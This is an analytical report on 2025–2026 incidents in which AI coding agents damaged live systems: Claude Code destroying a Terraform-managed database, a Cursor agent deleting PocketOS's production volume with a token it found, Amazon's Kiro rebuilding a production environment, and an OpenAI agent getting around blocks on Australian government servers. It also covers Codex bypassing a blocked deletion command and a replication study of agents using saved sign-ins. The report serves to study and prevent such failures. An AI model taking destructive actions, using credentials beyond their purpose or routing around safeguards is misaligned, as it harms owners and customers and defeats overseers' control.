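Deletion protection is probably the most worthwhile safeguard, because it would have saved the database even after all the earlier mistakes. Terraform and AWS each have a setting for it. According to HashiCorp, Terraform's setting rejects any plan that would destroy the protected object, but the protection lapses if someone removes the object's entry from the configuration. The AWS setting makes AWS refuse to delete the database. AWS turns it on by default for databases that users create through its website, but Grigorev had created his with Terraform.

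At about three each morning, an automated job tests whether the database can be restored. It builds a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checks that it can read from the new database. The job then shuts this copy down, so that Grigorev pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. If production fails, he can start the latest copy in its place. He also exports backups as files to separate storage that keeps earlier versions.

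In the post-mortem he was considering separate AWS accounts for development and production, but by the time of the interview he had decided they were too much extra work for a one-person project, and he knowingly accepts the risk. For anything serious, he largely agrees with Madden at Prisma that the agent should have no access to production at all. He cites a post he saw about OpenAI's agent Codex, which was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a short program that did the same thing.

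### Grigorev's fault or the tool's

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes, and he repeats in the interview that he doesn't blame Claude. The facts support him. He rejected correct advice to save a few dollars, turned off the prompts, and let an agent run a command that HashiCorp says people typically won't want to use on long-lived production systems. Many commenters on Hacker News were harsher. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* also blames poor supervision and broad permissions, and suggests that Claude lacked the context to understand what the second website meant.

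That last point is doubtful. Claude had warned against combining the two projects, and if the interview is accurate, Grigorev had told it to leave production alone. The agent had also replaced the state file. Its session therefore contained the information needed to question the destroy command, and a careful human assistant would have run the preview first. Grigorev's case alone can't show how often agents make this mistake, and researchers have since tried to reproduce Terraform deletions in test environments.

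Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when her article appeared in March. It has since changed Claude Code in a way that partly supports the tool's critics. Version 2.1.183, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) dates to June 19, added a check to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode now blocks terraform destroy unless the user asked to destroy that specific stack, or set of infrastructure. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from August 14.

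The new check would not have helped Grigorev with the settings he used. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that the mode that bypasses permissions also turns off these checks and should be used only in isolated environments. Many users seem to ignore this advice, since Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Users can still block a command with a "deny rule", which applies in every mode.

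In auto mode, the reviewing model would probably have blocked the command, partly because it treats a boundary the user states in the conversation as a reason to block. But the agent could then have asked Grigorev for permission, and he might well have agreed, because he still believed that only duplicates would be deleted. A block would have been much more useful if it had included Terraform's list of what the command would delete.

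Grigorev's verdict is fair about the decisions, since he made the important ones and had several chances to stop. It is less useful for preventing another incident, since most of his own remedies work even if he is just as careless next time. He thinks he might be, and when asked where he drew the line on safeguards, he said his remaining problem was overconfidence in his Terraform skills.

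## A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database with a token it found (April 2026)

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in staging. Unlike Grigorev, who had knowingly given Claude Code access to production, Crane did not know that a file the agent could read contained a token with permission to delete his customers' data.

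Crane gave PocketOS's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X that he wrote while he still thought three months of data might be lost. Abdelwahab replied for Railway a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered the data. The two accounts agree on the request that caused the deletion but differ on much of the rest.

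### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Deleting a volume requires a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The volume held the production database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

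It is less certain why a repair in staging reached production. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This answer is no better evidence than the Replit agent's "panic", but the guess does fit Railway's design. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Abdelwahab had published earlier, includes code in which one volume can have separate storage in several environments, and the agent's request named a volume but no environment.

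The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane's post puts it "yesterday afternoon", but he also calls April 23 the day before the incident and says it happened on a Friday afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Cursor* also give April 24, though press reports disagree about the date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the post to Saturday, April 25, but then calls Sunday the day after the incident. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date April 27.

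### What the token was for and what it allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to PocketOS's services. He writes that nothing on Railway's site warned him the token could do anything else. Abdelwahab does not dispute the purpose, but adds that the token had account-wide access, the broadest of the four kinds listed in Railway's *Public API*.

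| Kind of access | What it reaches | What Railway recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts and local development |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace, a team's shared area | A team's automation |
| Project token | One environment of one project, such as staging | Deployments |
| User-granted permissions (OAuth) | What the user has approved | Outside apps that act for the user |

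When an app uses user-granted permissions, the user chooses on a consent screen which workspaces or projects to share with it, according to Railway's *Scopes and User Consent*. The app gets viewer, member or administrator access, and each access token expires after an hour.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environments and resources, since a project token is limited to one environment, but right about operations. *Empty Pockets*, The Daily WTF's critique of Crane's post, describes going through the steps of creating a project token and finding no way to restrict what it could do within its environment. If Crane had made a project token to manage his production domains, it could still have deleted his production database.

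Abdelwahab is too generous to Railway when he says "the right scope existed." A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but Railway offered no token limited to changing domains. He concedes that the site didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Posts on Railway's forum suggest that Crane's mistake was easy to make. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a user named jjao asked for help with a token that kept failing. jjao was advised to replace the workspace token with an account token, which worked, and admitted not having known the two were different. In *api token read only access*, a thread started by mariocodesforfun, another user asked for a read-only token for peace of mind when using AI agents.

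### Why only the dashboard had an undo

Railway gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through its website dashboard, but it erased volumes immediately when a program deleted them through the API. Abdelwahab's earlier post describes the dashboard process. The user prepared the change and then confirmed it. Railway checked that the user was an administrator and asked for a two-factor code if the account used one. It then marked the volume for deletion, emailed the administrators and erased the volume only after the 48 hours had passed.

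Railway's deletion code applied this delay only if the request specified it and identified the user and the prepared change. Otherwise it deleted the volume immediately. The agent used an older API operation that, as Railway's chief executive Jake Cooper told Leib, lacked the delay.

The difference made some sense when only people used the dashboard and only scripts used the API. People click the wrong button, so they need an undo. Developers write scripts in advance and presumably test them, and nobody is at the keyboard to answer a question while a script runs. Abdelwahab describes the API's rule as a contract that release pipelines rely on: a program authenticates and makes a request, and Railway carries it out.

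Within days of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour soft delete to the API. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, so with this change in place he could probably have undone the deletion himself that afternoon.

Soft delete protects the volume but not the records inside the database. Railway's API can also reset database passwords, so a program could log in with a new password and empty the tables. The volume would still be there, so Railway would have no deletion to cancel, and the customer would need a backup.

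### Were the backups destroyed?

Crane wrote that the backups were deleted with the database because Railway stores them in the same volume. He quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. He added that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, even if the customer hasn't set up any backups.

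PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so Crane was wrong to fear that no recent copy survived. He may have been right about the ordinary backups, though. Railway's repairs, as Abdelwahab lists them, include a delay on "the delete on the backups themselves", which suggests that the old operation did delete them. Abdelwahab doesn't say which kind of backup the recovered data came from. Either way, PocketOS could not see or restore a recent copy without Railway's help. Grigorev had been in much the same position with AWS two months earlier.

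### The weekend without bookings

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS was running again on the three-month-old copy, which lacked every booking made since. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within those three months no longer had PocketOS accounts, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

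Crane complained that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Many reports, including the OECD's AI-generated summary and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, use that figure to call the incident a 30-hour outage, but it does not measure how long PocketOS was offline. The missing records took about two days to return, according to Computing.

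Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, but Tom's Hardware reproduces his message dated Monday, April 27. Time zones could explain the difference. Crane now praised Cooper for restoring the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, counting from when he and Crane got in touch. But according to Crane's original post, Cooper had already replied to him on X that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The technical work may well have taken half an hour, but Crane waited two days for it. By then his complaint had spread widely, and it had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April. Other customers can't count on that kind of attention, so Crane has good reason to demand that hosts publish how quickly they will recover lost data.

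### Who should have prevented it

Crane blamed Cursor and, more heavily, Railway. He said that Cursor advertises protection against destructive commands, that he had paid for Anthropic's best model, and that his project had explicit safety rules. He concluded that instructions to a model are only advice and that enforcement has to come from the services it connects to.

Crane's conclusion is sound, but his case against Cursor is incomplete. The rule the agent quoted from its instructions forbids destructive commands in git, a version control program. It does not mention cloud storage, though a sensible reader would extend it. More importantly, Crane does not say which approval settings he was using or whether Cursor prompted anyone for approval before sending the request, so it is hard to know whether Cursor's controls failed or someone at PocketOS had switched them off. The Daily WTF assumes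 someone had switched them off, but the documentation it relies on covers special connections to outside services, and this agent sent its request with an ordinary terminal command.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have replied publicly at the time. Leib asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither article includes a reply. Tom's Hardware also reported seeing no statement from either company.

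The Daily WTF criticizes Crane for leaving his own company out of the blame. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a readable file, missed a documented warning about its backups, and depended on one supplier for both live data and recent copies. These criticisms are mostly fair. A daily copy stored with another company would have spared the rental firms most of their trouble, and PocketOS could have arranged it without Railway's help. The article goes too far in treating the token as part of the project's source code, since Crane and Abdelwahab say only that it was in a file on the machine.

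The most effective remedy was a delay on deletions, and Railway had the least excuse for not applying it to the API, because it had already built the delay for the dashboard and needed only days to extend it.

### Agents using services built for people and scripts

Abdelwahab argues that the assumptions behind Railway's API hold less well for agents. He writes that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift. He adds that an agent often can't tell which storage a business depends on, and that after a mistake it tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. He gives no figures for these claims, and the evidence from other cases is mixed. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was wrong about what his destroy command would delete, and the agent that wiped a developer's Supabase database in July 2026 stopped and reported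 the damage.

A person or a script with Crane's token could have deleted the volume just as quickly. The Daily WTF argues that an API is right to treat a request with valid credentials as intentional, and that the proper protection is to use narrow tokens and store them carefully. Abdelwahab's own earlier post supports this objection. It opens with engineers who wipe out production by applying the wrong configuration and blames their tools for making that so easy, so Railway knew before April that people make this mistake.

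The objection is correct about how much damage the token allowed, but it doesn't account for how likely that damage was. A script for managing domains would never have deleted a volume, because nobody would have included that step. An employee with a login problem in staging would have had to search unrelated files, take a token meant for domains and use it to delete storage. Most people would have hesitated before finishing. The token's intended purpose existed only in Crane's memory, much as Lemkin's code freeze existed only in a chat. An agent can search a whole project in seconds and try any credential it finds, so a permission that might have gone unused for years becomes an immediate danger.

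Agents therefore make an old weakness more dangerous, and the remedies would also protect against careless people. Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, but that would also stop legitimate scripts that run unattended. Soft delete is a particularly good remedy because it delays the deletion, so a script can finish its work and the owner has two days to notice a mistake.

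Railway was also seeking these new users. Crane notes that the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted its MCP server, which lets agents manage projects. In Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), an interview from that spring, Cooper said that the company had given agents high priority for six months because people would use them to build and deploy software. He also said that agents would need to learn when to ask a person to step in.

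Abdelwahab recommends the MCP server as a safer route because it uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and offers only a fixed set of tools. He overstates its protection when he claims that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, since an agent with terminal access can ignore the server and use any stronger token it finds, as PocketOS's agent did. Railway's "Guardrails" feature, which Cooper called topical after the incident, would not have helped either, because its two policies at the time restricted public web addresses and network connections, not deletion.

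By December 2026, Railway's ordinary tokens still did not restrict the types of action they could be used for. Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token that works for the task, which again leaves the limit to the model's judgement. It also advises agents working in a user's terminal to use the command-line tool, and its page for coding agents shows an assistant reporting that it is "signed in as you". According to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it until November, but administrators can now do both. However, Railway's *Access Groups* warns that restricting team members' access does not restrict the workspace's tokens.

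Other services have gone further in letting customers limit what a token can do. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that since October 6, Supabase customers can limit a token to chosen projects and to reading or writing, and that Supabase's agent connection enforces those limits. Before that, anyone using a token to connect an agent had to give the agent full access. Allam's *Custom access and saved presets for API keys* (2026) describes a similar change at Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for software companies. Its customers can now set each key's access separately in 15 areas.

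New options don't restrict tokens that people created earlier and forgot. The website host SpinupWP began letting customers restrict tokens to particular servers in December, but existing tokens keep their access to the whole account, according to SpinupWP's *API* (2026). Railway invalidated every user token, including old ones, on October 21, 2026, but for an unrelated reason. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) explains that this followed an attack in which one of Railway's internal systems accepted a credential meant only for building software.

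## Amazon's outages and the dispute over AI's part in them (2025 and 2026)

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each described their losses publicly under their own names. The accounts of Amazon's outages come either from unnamed employees and leaked documents or from the company's press statements, and the two sets of accounts disagree about whether AI caused any of the outages. Amazon also has thousands of software engineers and long-established procedures for changing live systems, which the three founders lacked. Its outages therefore test whether such procedures still work when an agent makes or suggests the change.

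### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its report. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

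An engineer whose test system is in a messy state may reasonably delete it and build a clean one from its infrastructure-as-code files. But in production, customers have no service until the rebuild is finished.

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer running it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

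Amazon responded almost immediately with a blog post that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program uses for a job) and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

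The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In its post, Amazon does not deny that the engineers were using Kiro or that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the interruption "brief" but gives no duration. Amazon is right that the damage was small. The far larger AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Reddit, Roblox and Snapchat, was a separate event that Reuters mentions only as background.

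Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

### The retail outages of March 2026

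Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst came on Thursday, March 5, when shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Downdetector, a website that collects outage complaints, received more than 22,000 reports, and Amazon attributed the problem to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

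Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, devoted part of the next weekly operations meeting to the outages. The briefing note, which the Financial Times obtained, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes another factor from the note, "novel GenAI usage" for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards.

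Roytburg reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions. The removal doesn't show which version was more accurate, because a manager might delete a statement that is true but embarrassing, or one that nobody has checked.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which incident this was, so Roytburg's headline that the site crashed because of the wiki advice goes further than Amazon's statement.

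The reply and the briefing note could both be true. The reply covers outages from a single week, while the note described a trend that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "Gen-AI assisted changes". An engineer who asks an AI tool what to do and then types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code.

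Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because the same post describes the AI tool's bad advice. Few people would call a colleague who gave the same advice unrelated to the outage. The old wiki page was also part of the cause, and an engineer who read it directly might have made the same mistake. But a person reading the page can see its date and notice that it mentions systems the company no longer uses, while an AI tool's summary may leave those clues out.

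### What "user error" leaves open

Amazon used the phrase "user error" for both the December interruption and the March incident. The phrase may be accurate, but AI may also have been a cause. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the December deletion happened because a person had set up a role that allowed it, the agent, Kiro, chose to do it, and AWS's procedures didn't require a second person's approval. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the interruption.

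Amazon is right that the role's permissions would have let any tool do the same. AWS has had failures of this kind without agents. Fortune (2021) reported that an automated program meant to make AWS's network more reliable set off a large outage in December 2021. But, as with PocketOS's token, Amazon's argument leaves out how likely the deletion was. Kiro apparently chose the deletion by itself, which an ordinary script could not have done.

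Amazon added safeguards only after the incidents, which The Decoder suggests fits badly with blaming users. This is a weaker argument against Amazon, because a company might easily introduce peer review after a purely human mistake. The new rule therefore isn't evidence that AI was at fault, but it does suggest that the fault lay partly in AWS's procedures and not just with one engineer.

Amazon's point about Kiro's default setting doesn't settle much either, because Amazon has not said whether the setting was on that day. If it was, an engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding what it would affect, as Grigorev did with Terraform. If it was off, the deletion may have gone ahead before anyone saw it. The senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits better with the setting being off.

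Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations.

| Evidence | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the Kiro session | What the engineers asked for, and whether they approved the deletion | Unnamed employees' descriptions |
| The role's permissions and their history | Who granted too much access, and whether an engineer could have made the same deletion by hand | Amazon's statement that the role was misconfigured |
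| The approval rules in force in December | Whether the engineers bypassed a rule or no rule applied | A report that AWS normally required a second approval, and Amazon's statement that it added mandatory peer review afterwards |
| Incident rates for comparable changes with and without AI | Whether AI tools make incidents more likely | No figures |

Much of this evidence probably exists. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem of the December event, and Amazon describes a regular process for reviewing its errors. In February Amazon said it had not seen compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. In March it told The Register that this was still true (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*), but it supplied no data that outsiders could analyse. Its claim is also weaker than saying it had evidence that AI tools made no difference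 to how often incidents occurred.

Both sides may have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro and similar tools. Its employees spoke after the company had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in four months while promoting AI, and some may have wanted to blame the tools. Researchers have since tried to recreate the Kiro deletion in a test environment. Such tests can show how readily an agent makes that choice, but not what happened at AWS.

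### The new review rules and their cost

After the December interruption, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production. The review restores the missing second opinion, whether a person or an agent prepares the change.

The rules for the retail site are less clear. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this. Business Insider then described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV's summary, engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the reset was meant to add "controlled friction" while the company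 prepared longer-term safeguards.

These reports are consistent if the reset covered every change to those systems, because Amazon denied only a rule aimed at engineers who use AI. A general rule is also easier to enforce. Under a rule only for AI-assisted changes, the engineer who followed the wiki advice might not have thought the change counted, and so might not have asked for the extra approval.

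Amazon doesn't appear to have published outage figures from before and after the reset, so the reset's effect is unknown. Some later statements suggest that the company has doubts about relying on reviewers. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI actions a broken model, because people become inconsistent when they repeat the same check. Peer review has this weakness too.

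Amazon still backs AI coding. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) publishes an October memo telling engineers that AI will be at the centre of their work. The memo also calls AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" measures and favours long-term outcomes. This correction is sensible because an engineer whose manager counts changes has a reason to rush them through review. Speed still matters, however. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that one AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

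Better figures on the burden of review come from another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the firm's shared code). The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

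The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. AI-labelled changes took roughly 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

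A company like Amazon that required two human reviews for every change would probably get either a long queue or many quick approvals. Limiting the rule to critical systems, as Amazon reportedly did, makes better use of reviewers' time. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) argues that AI now produces too much code for people to inspect all of it. After AI more than doubled Spotify's monthly merged changes, the company revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). These measures catch bad changes or limit their damage even when a reviewer has missed them.

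### Do AI-assisted changes make live systems less reliable?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It found that people who used AI more reported more "instability", DORA's term for how often releases fail or need rework. They also reported better code quality and better organisational performance (RedMonk, 2025).

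The survey can't show that AI caused the instability. It ran from June 13 to July 21, 2025, and respondents described both their use of AI and their releases. A team under pressure to deliver might adopt more AI and also release more broken software. DORA compares people with similar traits, environments and processes, but this only accounts for differences that the survey measured. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput "often at the cost of stability", which is a stronger causal claim than the survey design supports. Harvey also told TechTarget that the 2025 effects are in standard deviations, so readers can't convert them into a number of outages.

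DORA's newest report, *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), estimates the cost of instability using a hypothetical example rather than new measurements. Kodus' *DORA 2026* gives the inputs. Before adopting AI, an organisation deploys software 50 times a year, and 5% of those deployments fail. After adopting AI, it deploys 56 times a year, and 6% fail. The expected number of failures rises from 2.5 to 3.36 a year. If each takes four hours to repair and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, the additional 0.86 failures cost $344,000, the figure InfoQ (2026) reports.

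DORA assumed the rise from 5% to 6%. Even without that rise, the organisation would have 0.3 more failures a year, costing $120,000, because it deploys more often. A company can therefore have more outages with AI even if each change is as safe as before.

He and colleagues found something close to this pattern. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly over the study, so each change was apparently no more likely to need undoing. But developers at the company were making many more changes, and the researchers estimate that the number of reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times.

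This is stronger evidence than a survey because it comes from the firm's own records and follows the same developers over time. But it is still seriously limited because developers chose when to adopt AI, the firm was unusually enthusiastic about it, and engineers may have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues had no data on outages, so they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

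*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports a similar result on reverts. Over 12 months, AI-generated code failed to build more often than human-written code, but engineers reverted it less often once it had passed review and automated checks. The failed builds took up time but didn't reach users. In production, the AI-generated code used more processing power and memory, a problem that revert counts wouldn't show.

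More recent data from CircleCI, which sells release pipelines, suggests that companies are adapting. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports on 22 million pipeline runs from August 2026. The success rate on main branches, the shared versions of code from which teams usually release, had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing failures faster. In *More code, less delivery*, Bowley criticizes an earlier CircleCI report, arguing that a pipeline run is not a deployment. A failed run may mean that the tests stopped a bad change before it reached customers.

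On this evidence, AI probably leads to more failures in total where companies release more changes without strengthening their checks. The evidence that an AI-assisted change is riskier than a human one is much weaker, at least for code that is reviewed and tested. That condition matters for Amazon because Kiro reportedly deleted an environment directly and the engineer in the March incident acted on bad advice, so a count of reverted AI-written code could easily miss both incidents.

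## Agents that use a browser with the user's sign-ins

A web page can pass every automated test and still have a button hidden behind a picture. An agent has to look at the page to find that kind of fault, so makers of coding tools let agents control a browser. The model receives the page's text or a screenshot and returns a tool call, such as clicking or typing text.

Agents also use browsers to read documentation, which may have changed since the model was trained, and to operate cloud dashboards. Some settings exist only on a hosting company's website, and an owner may find it easier to let the agent use the site than to create an access token. In either case, the agent acts with the owner's sign-in.

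### Fresh and signed-in profiles

A browser keeps its history, saved passwords and cookies in a folder called a profile. A cookie is a short piece of text that the browser sends back to a website with each request, and one of these cookies holds the session data that keeps a person signed in.

A fresh browser profile has no cookies, but it is enough for reading public documentation or checking the shop's search page. Operating a dashboard requires a signed-in profile. The owner can set one up for the agent and sign in only to the hosting account, or let the agent use their everyday profile with all its other sign-ins.

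A signed-in browser session often gives an agent more access than a token would. Railway's customers could limit a token to one environment, but a website session normally allows everything the person can do on the site. Two-factor codes don't help much, because the person has usually entered the code before the agent uses the session.

Websites have some protections that APIs lack. If PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, Crane would have had 48 hours to undo it. But an agent that can click "Delete" can also click through a confirmation prompt.

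### An OpenAI agent on Australian government websites

In June 2026, an experimental model that OpenAI was running for internal training and evaluation gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance. This is the best-known case of an agent entering a restricted part of a website, though it did not involve a saved sign-in. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the agent was doing web research to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent ran commands and read source code on the server, but nobody had asked it to write or deploy software.

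Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, made the breach public in New York. He said that the agent met repeated blocks, found a way around them, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). In its first notice to the government, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had therefore exploited a flaw in the website.

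OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, during a review it began after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10 by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

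Albanese called the delay and the way notice was given unacceptable. He announced a taskforce led by his department and said the government would seek advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. A forensic investigation was already under way. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregate statistics, not individuals' medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

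On September 28, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the access and its handling of it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The company says it has added network restrictions, wider monitoring and controls to block live internet access. These measures don't depend on the model accepting a refusal, which it failed to do in June.

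OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the model accessed credentials. The company reported no evidence of this in its September 10 notice, but Gibson's summary of the later statement includes credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more between the two accounts.

The later statement also covers three other government websites, including one that publishes crime statistics. The Victorian health department's case is the most like those of coding agents. OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key there and used it to query a reporting system for settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible. PocketOS's agent had also found a key and used it without knowing what the owner intended it for.

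### The same errand with a saved sign-in

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Medicare case offline, along with matched controls. In their version, the agent's browser has a saved sign-in that opens the portal's restricted area. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models used the sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and never entered it in 30 control sessions.

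Unlike the agent in the rebuilt case, the agent in June had no account to use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct the mechanism where a report gives none, and that a replication that departs from the report can misstate the harm. Their result therefore shows what models tend to do when a sign-in happens to be available, as it is to a coding agent in its user's everyday browser, but not how often a model would break into a server.

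With only fifteen sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, if the sessions count as independent. Even the lower end is high. The zero in the controls confirms that the sign-in gave the agents access, but it doesn't measure their restraint, because Wang and colleagues check in advance that even a program written to act recklessly can't cause the harm in a control.

How badly the models behaved is also debatable. An employee who needed a figure would probably just open the portal that has it if their browser was already signed in. But the employee knows who set up the sign-in and why, and an agent usually doesn't. If the owner gives the agent a fresh browser profile, the agent doesn't have to guess what an existing sign-in is for.

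A fresh browser profile is only a partial barrier on the user's own computer. An agent with terminal access may be able to start the user's everyday browser unless a sandbox or a separate user account prevents it.

### Screenshots in public repositories

Command-line tools save sign-ins too, and in 2026 coding agents used them to publish private pictures. The security company Glow reports in *PixelLeak* (September 29, 2026) that it found more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, where many companies store their code. Developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies, had published the images. Corvin's *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (2026) gives a more exact number of organisations.

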